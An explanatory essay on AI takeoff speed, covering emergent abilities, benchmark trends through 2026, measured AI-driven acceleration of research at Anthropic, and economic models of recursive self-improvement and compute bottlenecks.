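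By Christiano's own final estimate, AlphaGo Zero reached the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts uses for a moderate discontinuity. Chess offers a rough test of his view that low investment in Go made the jump possible, because people had put much more work into chess programs. DeepMind applied the same approach to chess with AlphaZero in 2017, and AI Impacts estimates from DeepMind's graph that its rating was just below 3,500. The best conventional program on the Swedish list was rated 3,529 in 2019. The two ratings aren't strictly comparable, but the approach doesn't seem to have produced a jump in chess like the ten-year one in Go.

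AlphaGo Zero went through the entire human range in a single three-day training run, so later versions surpassed its slightly superhuman ones within hours. The field took decades to cover the same range because people first had to invent the method. Christiano agreed that takeoff would be extremely fast if AI improved AI in the way AlphaZero learned games. Research is probably harder to learn this way. A program can play millions of games, each with a definite result, while an experiment in AI research may take weeks and still be hard to interpret.

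### Abilities that appear suddenly with scale

Language models raised the question again, this time as whether abilities appear suddenly as models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored close to zero, while those with 13 billion or more did far better than chance.

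Such jumps can mislead experts. In one test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers thought its design might be the reason. Google's PaLM, which has the same general design, later beat chance when scaled up to 540 billion parameters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that abilities often seem to appear suddenly because of how they are scored. Suppose a problem has ten steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If each step succeeds independently, steady gains in accuracy on the steps produce very uneven gains in the score.

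| Accuracy on each step | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 100% | 100% |

Wei and colleagues had already seen part of this. On six of their tasks, the probability that small models assigned to the right answer rose with model size while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought all-or-nothing scoring explained the jumps only partly at best, because some jumps also occurred on tasks where the model chooses among a few options. The smoother measure also didn't let them predict when the score would jump.

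The textbook account *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the sudden jumps as contested and shows them disappearing under smooth measures. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that smooth measures remove only some of the jumps.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the sudden leaps that remain. Developers normally train one model of each size, so they can't tell an effect of size from luck. Zhao and colleagues trained small models hundreds of times on addition, changing only the random starting point, and then tested them on longer sums than they had practised. At many sizes, some models had learned a method that worked on longer sums and others had not, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size, but a graph with one model per size could still show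 a leap if one model happened to fail and the next size up happened to succeed.

The two groups remained when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure of error. They found something similar in a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its last layers and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly every copy failed to give answers in the right format. At 10% the copies split into two groups, and above 20% every copy succeeded. A model three times the size succeeded consistently at 10%.

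The models were small and the skills simple, but the result suggests that a single model can make a real jump even if the odds of success change smoothly. The number of developers trying would also matter. If a training run has a 10% chance of producing some ability, and ten developers each do one independent run, there is a 65% chance that at least one will succeed. With more developers, the first success would tend to come earlier and from a smaller model, and the others might need several attempts to match it.

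Smooth underlying progress is also of limited comfort if an ability is useful only once it is complete, as with the boats that could not quite reach the next island. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent when a finer measure shows it growing continuously. For takeoff, that depends on which measure tracks what the AI can accomplish.

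### Broad measures up to late 2026

Jumps on single tasks might average out across many tasks. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

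Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Epoch's September 2026 estimate is 14 points a year. At that rate, the best score should have risen about 15 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to Astra. It rose 17, which put it less than two months ahead of the trend. The index therefore shows a clear change of pace in 2024 but no jump at Astra large enough for AI Impacts to count. However, an average can hide a jump in one important ability, and the index doesn't show where human performance falls.

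METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures time horizons instead. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to how long the tasks took the people. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
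| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated that the horizon at an 80% success rate was doubling every 4.2 months.

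METR's estimates for individual models are very imprecise. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is 11 times the bottom, or about three and a half doublings, which is ten months of progress at 89 days per doubling. A jump of several months could therefore easily go unnoticed in a single estimate, though the trend across many models is more reliable.

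METR also has too few very long tasks to measure the longest time horizons reliably. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it called measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and Claude Mythos Preview had reached that point. Horizons rose quickly but fairly regularly until early 2026. We can't use them to tell whether models since then have stayed on the same path.

### How a score can leap while ability climbs

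Scores on some individual benchmarks have risen much more abruptly than these trends. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and people can solve all of them. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the highest score among leading models was 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

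Scores also rose quickly on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports a best score of about 5% when the test appeared in July 2025 and 97.6% for Astra in September 2026. The second score is on a corrected version of the test, which Epoch cut from 50 problems to 43 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

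Even if a model improves steadily, its percentage score on a test will rise abruptly if the problems are all about equally hard. Suppose a model's ability starts at zero and increases by ten points a year, and it solves every problem whose difficulty is below its ability. If the difficulties are spread evenly from 0 to 100, its score rises by ten percentage points a year for ten years. If they all lie between 50 and 60, its score stays at 0% for five years and then rises to 100% in the sixth.

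One way to allow for this is to compare odds, the share of the test a model gets right divided by the share it gets wrong. On ARC-AGI-3, the best odds were about 1 to 200 in March, 1 to 2.3 in July and 1.7 to 1 in September. They doubled 6.4 times in the first four months and twice in the next six weeks, or about one and a half times a month in both periods. The raw score rose 30 percentage points in the first period and 33 in the second, so most of the apparent acceleration comes from measuring progress in percentage points. Three results from two companies can't establish a trend, though, and steady progress at this rate is still extremely fast.

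Benchmark designers also look for tasks that current AI does poorly, and a new benchmark gives developers a reason to work on those tasks. Rapid gains are therefore more likely on new benchmarks than in AI abilities generally.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard set-up and, on the same day, 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context. Only the standard result is comparable with the March figure. But someone using the model would presumably choose the better set-up, so for them the change in software added 37 points at once.

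### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find short-term predictions they disagreed on, but found one in mathematics. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six very hard problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold in any year up to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%.

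In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. This result made Yudkowsky's forecast the better one. The contest's graders marked DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI hired former medallists to mark its own.

Yudkowsky had given AI's success about twice the probability that Christiano had. Someone who trusted them equally beforehand should therefore raise Yudkowsky's share of that trust from 50% to 67%. If AI had failed, his share would have fallen only to 48%, since both men expected failure. It would take five independent results like this one, all favoring Yudkowsky, to raise his share from 50% to 97%.

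The result is also better evidence of how fast AI was improving than of whether it improves in jumps. In 2024, DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, one short of gold, although they needed up to three days for some problems. AI therefore reached silver before gold in mathematics, though sooner than Christiano expected. He had also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem in the contest at less than 4%, and neither company's model solved the sixth problem in 2025.

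### No single date for human level

Even within one task, the date when AI became slightly better than people depends on which people we mean. Go programs passed beginners before 1987, most hobbyists by about 2011, a professional in 2015 and everyone in 2017. The dates are much further apart across tasks. Computers passed the best chess players about a decade before they passed the best Go players. In September 2026, Astra could solve nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems, but in the standard set-up it failed at more than a third of a test made of games that people can solve.

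Suppose AI overtakes people at ten skills, one per year. Each year it is slightly better than people at something, but it is never slightly better at all ten skills at once. When it passes them at the tenth, it has been ahead at the first for nine years, so gaining the last missing skill could cause a jump.

We can't get a date from time horizons either. A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, and it may fail some that take ten minutes. AI research as a whole does have a definite crossover point, even if AI's skills are uneven. To find out how close AI is to that point, we have to measure its effect on the people doing the research.

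## How much does AI speed up AI research today?

Christiano's marker for the crossover point in AI research is AI doubling the pace of the whole field. By November 2026, Anthropic was close to that speedup in its own work. It was improving its Claude models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and AI was probably responsible for most of the change. There is no good evidence yet that AI has doubled the pace of the whole field.

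People also cite much larger numbers, but these usually measure how well AI does a single task, how much code it writes, or how much research it "leads." All three can be high while research as a whole speeds up only a little.

### Speed on a single task

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make that code run as fast as possible. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

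Anthropic warns that this is not a speed-up in real training, because the result depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Optimising code is also a small part of research. If it takes 2% of a project's time, an AI that did it instantly would shorten the project by only 2%.

Claude can also do longer pieces of research when people set the question. In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% matched the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. A team of Claude agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computation. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

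Claude's judgement about what to try next is harder to assess. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whose choice was better. This judge preferred the best model's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But in 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' choices only about 20% of the time. Claude is getting better at spotting mistakes, but we can't conclude from these figures that it has better judgement than the researchers.

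Anthropic says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still falls far short of them at choosing the goals. For now, people are also better at deciding which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

### More code than research

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This figure counts lines that Anthropic could trace to Claude. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

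Suppose a researcher writes 100 lines of code a day, and AI adds 400 lines for charts and tools that nobody would have bothered to make otherwise. AI now writes 80% of the code and total output is five times as high, but the research may be no faster. Anthropic describes a similar case in which Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But nobody would have done the work without AI, so no existing project finished four years sooner.

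Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, points out that if other work strictly limits research, faster coding can increase the amount of code only so far. Suppose each result requires a fixed amount of code, and coding used to take half of a researcher's time. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could produce only twice as many results, and so only twice as much code. The eightfold rise in code would require coding to have taken at least seven-eighths of the researcher's time. It seems more likely that each result now comes with much more code.

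A new bottleneck may slow the extra code before it becomes a finished product. At Anthropic, that bottleneck has been how much code people can review.

### What researchers think of their own speed

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. By October, staff using the company's most capable internal model reported producing around 12 times as much on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

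People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 real tasks from their own projects. METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI on. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. The tools were much weaker than today's, so the trial is a poor guide to how much AI helps now, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates.

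METR later tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but some developers no longer wanted to work without AI or held back tasks they wanted to use it for. This probably removed many of the tasks where AI helped most, so the new trial could easily underestimate the benefit.

Anthropic has also relied on surveys of its own staff to judge the risks of automated research. METR (2026) reviewed one such survey in May and concluded that it provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. The reports of a twelvefold gain came from informal Slack polls that employees had answered with little effort, and METR considered the answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

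Even if every employee really were 12 times as productive, research might be only twice as fast. Suppose employees' work used to take up 55% of a project's time, and waiting for experiments took up the other 45%. Cutting the work time to a twelfth would still leave the project taking just under half as long as before.

### How much research does Claude lead?

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the index's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads," meaning it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

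By Anthropic's own figures, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company based these figures on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work.

The same index could correspond to very different research speed-ups. Suppose its percentages are shares of the time research took before AI. If the 26% now took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be 1.35 times as fast. If AI also doubled the speed of the 64% on which it collaborates, research would be 2.4 times as fast. But if half of every project's time was spent waiting for experiments that AI could not shorten, these speed-ups would fall to 1.15 and 1.4 times.

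In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern," a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the priorities. The report is OpenAI's account of its own system, and it doesn't show how much faster the company's research has become.

### The evidence for a doubling at Anthropic

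The best evidence on research speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including the test scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

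METR mainly used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

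The index could exaggerate the change because it consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. But METR was confident that faster growth in training computation, one of the most obvious explanations other than AI, had not caused the acceleration.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but regarded that figure as very uncertain. Other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. We need the figure to test Christiano's marker, which concerns the speed-up from AI. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress would still be 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution. AI would therefore make research 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast.

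The result changes considerably with the assumptions:

| Pace compared with before October 2025 | Speed-up if AI caused 50% of the increase | Speed-up if AI caused 80% | Speed-up if AI caused 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 3 times | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

The table assumes that AI gave researchers no help before October 2025, which is too pessimistic. If AI had already been making research 25% faster, the central estimate would rise from 1.7 to exactly 2; if 10% faster, to 1.8. METR's trial suggests that AI tools from early 2025 did not always help experienced programmers, but it covered too few people and too narrow a range of work to settle how much such tools helped at Anthropic.

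Anthropic's estimates rose to nearly the same level. In the public version of a document from August, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

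KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought the public document understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. However, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

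Anthropic's technical reports on its models gave lower figures. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an acceleration of at least 1.5 times from the Claude Opus 5.5 report and about 1.7 times from the Claude Haiku 5.5 report. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher than the 1.7 because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR also says that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

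Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him promising that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

### Has AI doubled the speed of the whole field?

Christiano's marker applies to the whole field, where the evidence of a speed-up is weaker. When METR included models from all developers, it found that progress since October 2025 had been only 1.4 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that increase too, the research speed-up would be about 1.3.

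METR offered two possible explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests. METR did not have the same access to other companies, so it could not check whether they had unreleased models that would raise the figure.

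The acceleration in Anthropic's progress became clear only when METR included unreleased models that had finished training between July and October 2026. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Epoch's index of public models, which has risen steadily since 2024, could therefore miss a speed-up for months.

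Better measurements would have to cover several companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says that the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several measures that companies could track, including the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour, which should rise if computers are taking over work from people.

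Current evidence does not show that AI has doubled the speed of the field, and even at Anthropic, a speed-up of 1.7 would be slightly less than a doubling. It would still mean that AI was adding 0.7 units of progress for every unit that people would have made alone. In the earlier model, where AI's contribution doubles every year, that is about half a year before the crossover. At that speed-up, Claude would already be an intermediate system, since its contribution to research would be comparable to that of the people at Anthropic.

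Anthropic's researchers told METR that this help came mainly from AI assisting people, and much less from AI working independently. That is closer to what Christiano predicted than to a sudden jump from no contribution to full automation. It also fits Yudkowsky's expectation that an intermediate system might have little visible effect outside the company that built it.

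## How long would the intermediate stage last?

AI was probably making research at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast by late 2026, so the best systems there may already count as intermediate. How soon far stronger systems replace them depends on whether each improvement in AI makes the next one arrive sooner. Better AI speeds up research, but further discoveries get harder because researchers tend to make the easiest ones first. Economists have a simple model for comparing these two effects, and many takeoff forecasts use a version of it.

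### A model of AI that improves itself

In the model, *A* is the efficiency of AI software. If *A* doubles, developers can get the same ability from half as much computation. *R* is research effort, meaning all the work that people and AI systems put into improving the software. *A* then grows at a proportional rate of

*R*^λ × *A*^(−β).

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times the effort, because researchers working in parallel often duplicate one another's work. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, calls this the "stepping on toes effect." The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly discoveries get harder to find. If β is 0.5, a fourfold improvement in software halves the pace that the same effort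 achieves.

For software to keep growing at a steady rate, *R*^λ has to rise as fast as *A*^β, where *R* is research effort and *A* is the level of software. Each doubling of effort then produces λ/β doublings of software, and this ratio is the returns to research, *r*.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies, so we can let *R* rise in proportion to *A*. The growth rate becomes *A*^(λ−β). Each doubling of *A* multiplies that rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

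If *r* is below 1, β is larger than λ and progress slows down. With λ − β at −0.2, for example, a doubling that takes 6 months is followed by doublings that take 6.9 and 7.9 months. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes 6 months. If *r* is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the one before. So progress does not necessarily accelerate when AI improves AI. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* points out that positive feedback loops exist in many other places. In a savings account, for example, interest earns interest, but at a fixed rate the balance always takes the same time to double.

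How much *r* exceeds 1 makes an enormous difference. This table follows two cases that both start with a six-month doubling:

| Doubling | Months if λ − β = 1 | Months if λ − β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 | 6 |
| 2nd | 3 | 5.2 |
| 3rd | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 4th | 0.75 | 4.0 |
| 5th | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| 10th | 0.01 (about 9 hours) | 1.7 |
| All doublings added together | 12 | 46 |

The totals come from the formula for a geometric series, 6/(1 − 2^(β−λ)). Christiano used the 12-month case as an illustration in his debate with Yudkowsky.

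It is an extreme case because, if λ is at most 1, λ − β can equal 1 only when λ is 1 and β is zero, meaning that extra copies never get in one another's way and discoveries never get harder. The 46-month case allows discoveries to get somewhat harder. For example, λ could be 1 and β 0.8, which makes *r* 1.25. But *r* alone does not determine how long the doublings take. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, *r* is still 1.25, yet the doublings take about 90 months in total.

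### Why the doublings cannot keep shrinking

In both cases, the arithmetic fits infinitely many doublings into a finite time, which is impossible. In the 12-month case, the 21st doubling would take 15 seconds, which is too short to run a useful experiment, let alone train a new model. Software efficiency must also have a ceiling, because any task needs some computation. In Davidson and Houlden's model, returns to research get worse as software approaches its limits, so progress eventually slows even if *r* starts well above 1.

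Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines the time from one AI to the successor it helps build. It finds that growth towards infinity at a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because that time would have to shrink towards zero. Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time.

Suppose that no doubling can take less than a month. In the 12-month case, ten doublings, which improve software about a thousandfold, would then take 17.5 months. But the first three would take 10.5 months with or without the limit. A one-month minimum therefore mainly slows the later stages and adds little to the early period, when AI is still only a few times as productive as people.

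### How large is *r*?

When software and research effort both grow steadily, *r* is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that software efficiency tripled each year. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the supply of chips grew about 3.3-fold, so the paper assumes that effort tripled too. That makes *r* equal to 1, the boundary between progress slowing down and speeding up.

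The figure for software is far from certain. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates, and if effort really tripled each year, those estimates imply very different values of *r*:

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Initial training, the largest models | 0.8 |
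| 3 times | Initial training | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | The whole development process | 1.1 |
| 10 times | The whole development process | 2.1 |

Research effort is also hard to measure. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. If that work now accounts for much of the company's research effort, total effort is growing faster than threefold a year, so the same software gains imply a lower *r*.

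A September 2026 paper gives somewhat higher estimates. Its authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. According to Dong Jing's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, the paper cites historical data from three areas of AI research, with central estimates of *r* from about 1.2 to 1.9. If those values held after full automation, progress would accelerate.

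But the estimates of *r* come from a period when AI researchers were getting more computing power every year. If a calculation credits the researchers with all the progress, its value of *r* will be too high for a future in which the number of researchers grows much faster than the number of chips.

### How much does better AI add to research?

The basic model assumes that research effort doubles whenever software does. Cunningham and colleagues drop this assumption and let effort rise in proportion to *A*^*s*, where *s* is the strength of the link between software and research effort. Progress then accelerates on its own only if *r* × *s* is greater than 1. If *r* is 1, a doubling of software must more than double research effort.

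They measure the link with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each doubling of effective training computation (computation multiplied by software efficiency) has added about 4.5 points to a model's score. For research effort to double over those 4.5 points, each point has to raise it by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%.

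Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point rise in a model's score has actually raised productivity by about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when coding tools had no clear effect on productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain, which is about 9% a point, compounded over the 16 points. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it describes people's own work, which is only part of research. On this evidence, AI was not yet strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips.

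The gain was probably uneven, so the average may understate what each recent point added. If the whole gain had come from the last eight of the sixteen points, each of those would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. If the true gain was only twofold but arrived in the same way, each would have added 9%. Cunningham and colleagues say the effect is probably growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the calculation is "very loose" and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

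AI could cross the threshold without anyone noticing. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a system can start to amplify its own progress before any acceleration becomes visible, much as a reactor can pass its critical point while still producing few neutrons. Progress can also be rapid without amplifying itself, for example because a company has excellent researchers. And several companies can cross the threshold together when none of them would alone. Suppose one unit of progress at either of two companies leads to 0.6 units of further progress there and 0.5 at the other, which copies its ideas. Neither company could sustain this process alone, but each unit of progress leads to 1.1 further units across the two companies.

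### A spurt instead of an explosion

AI might also speed up progress for a while and then run out of things it can improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training process with two parts, where AI can reduce the cost of only one. If each part accounts for half the cost, even eliminating the cost of that part would only halve the total. Some software also has little room to improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can never become more than twice as fast on that chip.

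AI will probably help most where it can check its results quickly, such as making a program run faster. It may help less with new model designs, because testing those takes longer and costs more. In that case, progress might speed up at first, then slow once the quick improvements run out.

A faster loop might also produce AI that is excellent at AI research and much less impressive elsewhere. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed doubts that automating AI research implies that general superintelligence will arrive shortly afterward. He calls the inference natural but questions it because companies have been aiming so directly at coding and AI research. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Cunningham and colleagues also think an acceleration in such narrow abilities is more likely in the near term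 than a broad one.

However, narrow progress could turn into broad progress. A system optimizing only its benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every field. If so, the difference between narrow and broad abilities would delay far stronger general AI but not prevent it.

### Would scarce computing power slow the loop?

The most important dispute about how long the intermediate stage would last concerns experiments. AI can supply almost unlimited thinking, but someone still has to test the ideas on real chips. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing for experiments and only 10% for final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A company that already uses so much of its computing for experiments may gain little from a million more researchers who all need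 chips to test their ideas.

Suppose research effort equals *L*^*s* × *E*^(1−*s*), where *L* is the amount of thinking and *E* is the computing power for experiments. If better software increases *L* while *E* stays the same, *s* again determines how much this raises research effort, and acceleration requires *r* to be greater than 1/*s*.

| Weight of thinking in research (*s*) | *r* must be greater than |
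|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.33 | 3 |

If a company divides its budget sensibly, an input's weight should match its share of spending. By another estimate in the same paper, researchers' salaries have made up roughly a third of the cost of developing large models. Taken at face value, this means software progress would need an *r* of 3 to accelerate on a fixed number of chips. That is higher than any of the estimates above, so even an *r* of 1.9 would be too low.

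But the weight could change once thinking becomes abundant. If AI researchers can replace expensive experiments with careful reasoning, thinking will matter more than it does today. If they can't, it will matter less, and a shortage of chips will hold research back. To find out which is true, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied how companies responded to changes in the relative price of labour and computing, but their results were inconclusive.

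There is also good reason to think that *E* would not stay the same. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given kind. The supply of experiments would then grow along with the supply of thinking, and the table would be too pessimistic. This holds only if researchers can learn what they need from small models. If they have to test each idea at the size of the best current model, the experiments get bigger as fast as the software gets more efficient, and the same chips can run no more of them than before.

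Gundlach and colleagues estimate that software progress has been much faster for the largest models than for small ones, which is some evidence that the gains from better software depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version of this with a formula in which ability equals computation multiplied by either software quality or computation, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of computation, raising software quality from 50 to 100 doubles ability, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing without more chips.

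They also offer a less pessimistic explanation. Companies have been building larger models every year, so they have had little reason to look for ideas other than those that work at large scale. A huge AI workforce with a fixed number of chips would have different priorities and might find improvements that people have ignored.

Better chips and bigger data centres would loosen the limit in any case. The world's supply of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, or 11-fold every two years. More capable AI also brings in more money, which pays for more chips. This loop can accelerate progress even when the software loop can't do so alone, but only as fast as the hardware can be built, and power shortages or a lack of capital could slow it further.

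The two sides' predictions therefore differ mainly in the short run. If chips limit research, the intermediate stage lasts at least as long as it takes to build a lot more of them, which probably means years. If they don't, the stage could end within a single generation of hardware.

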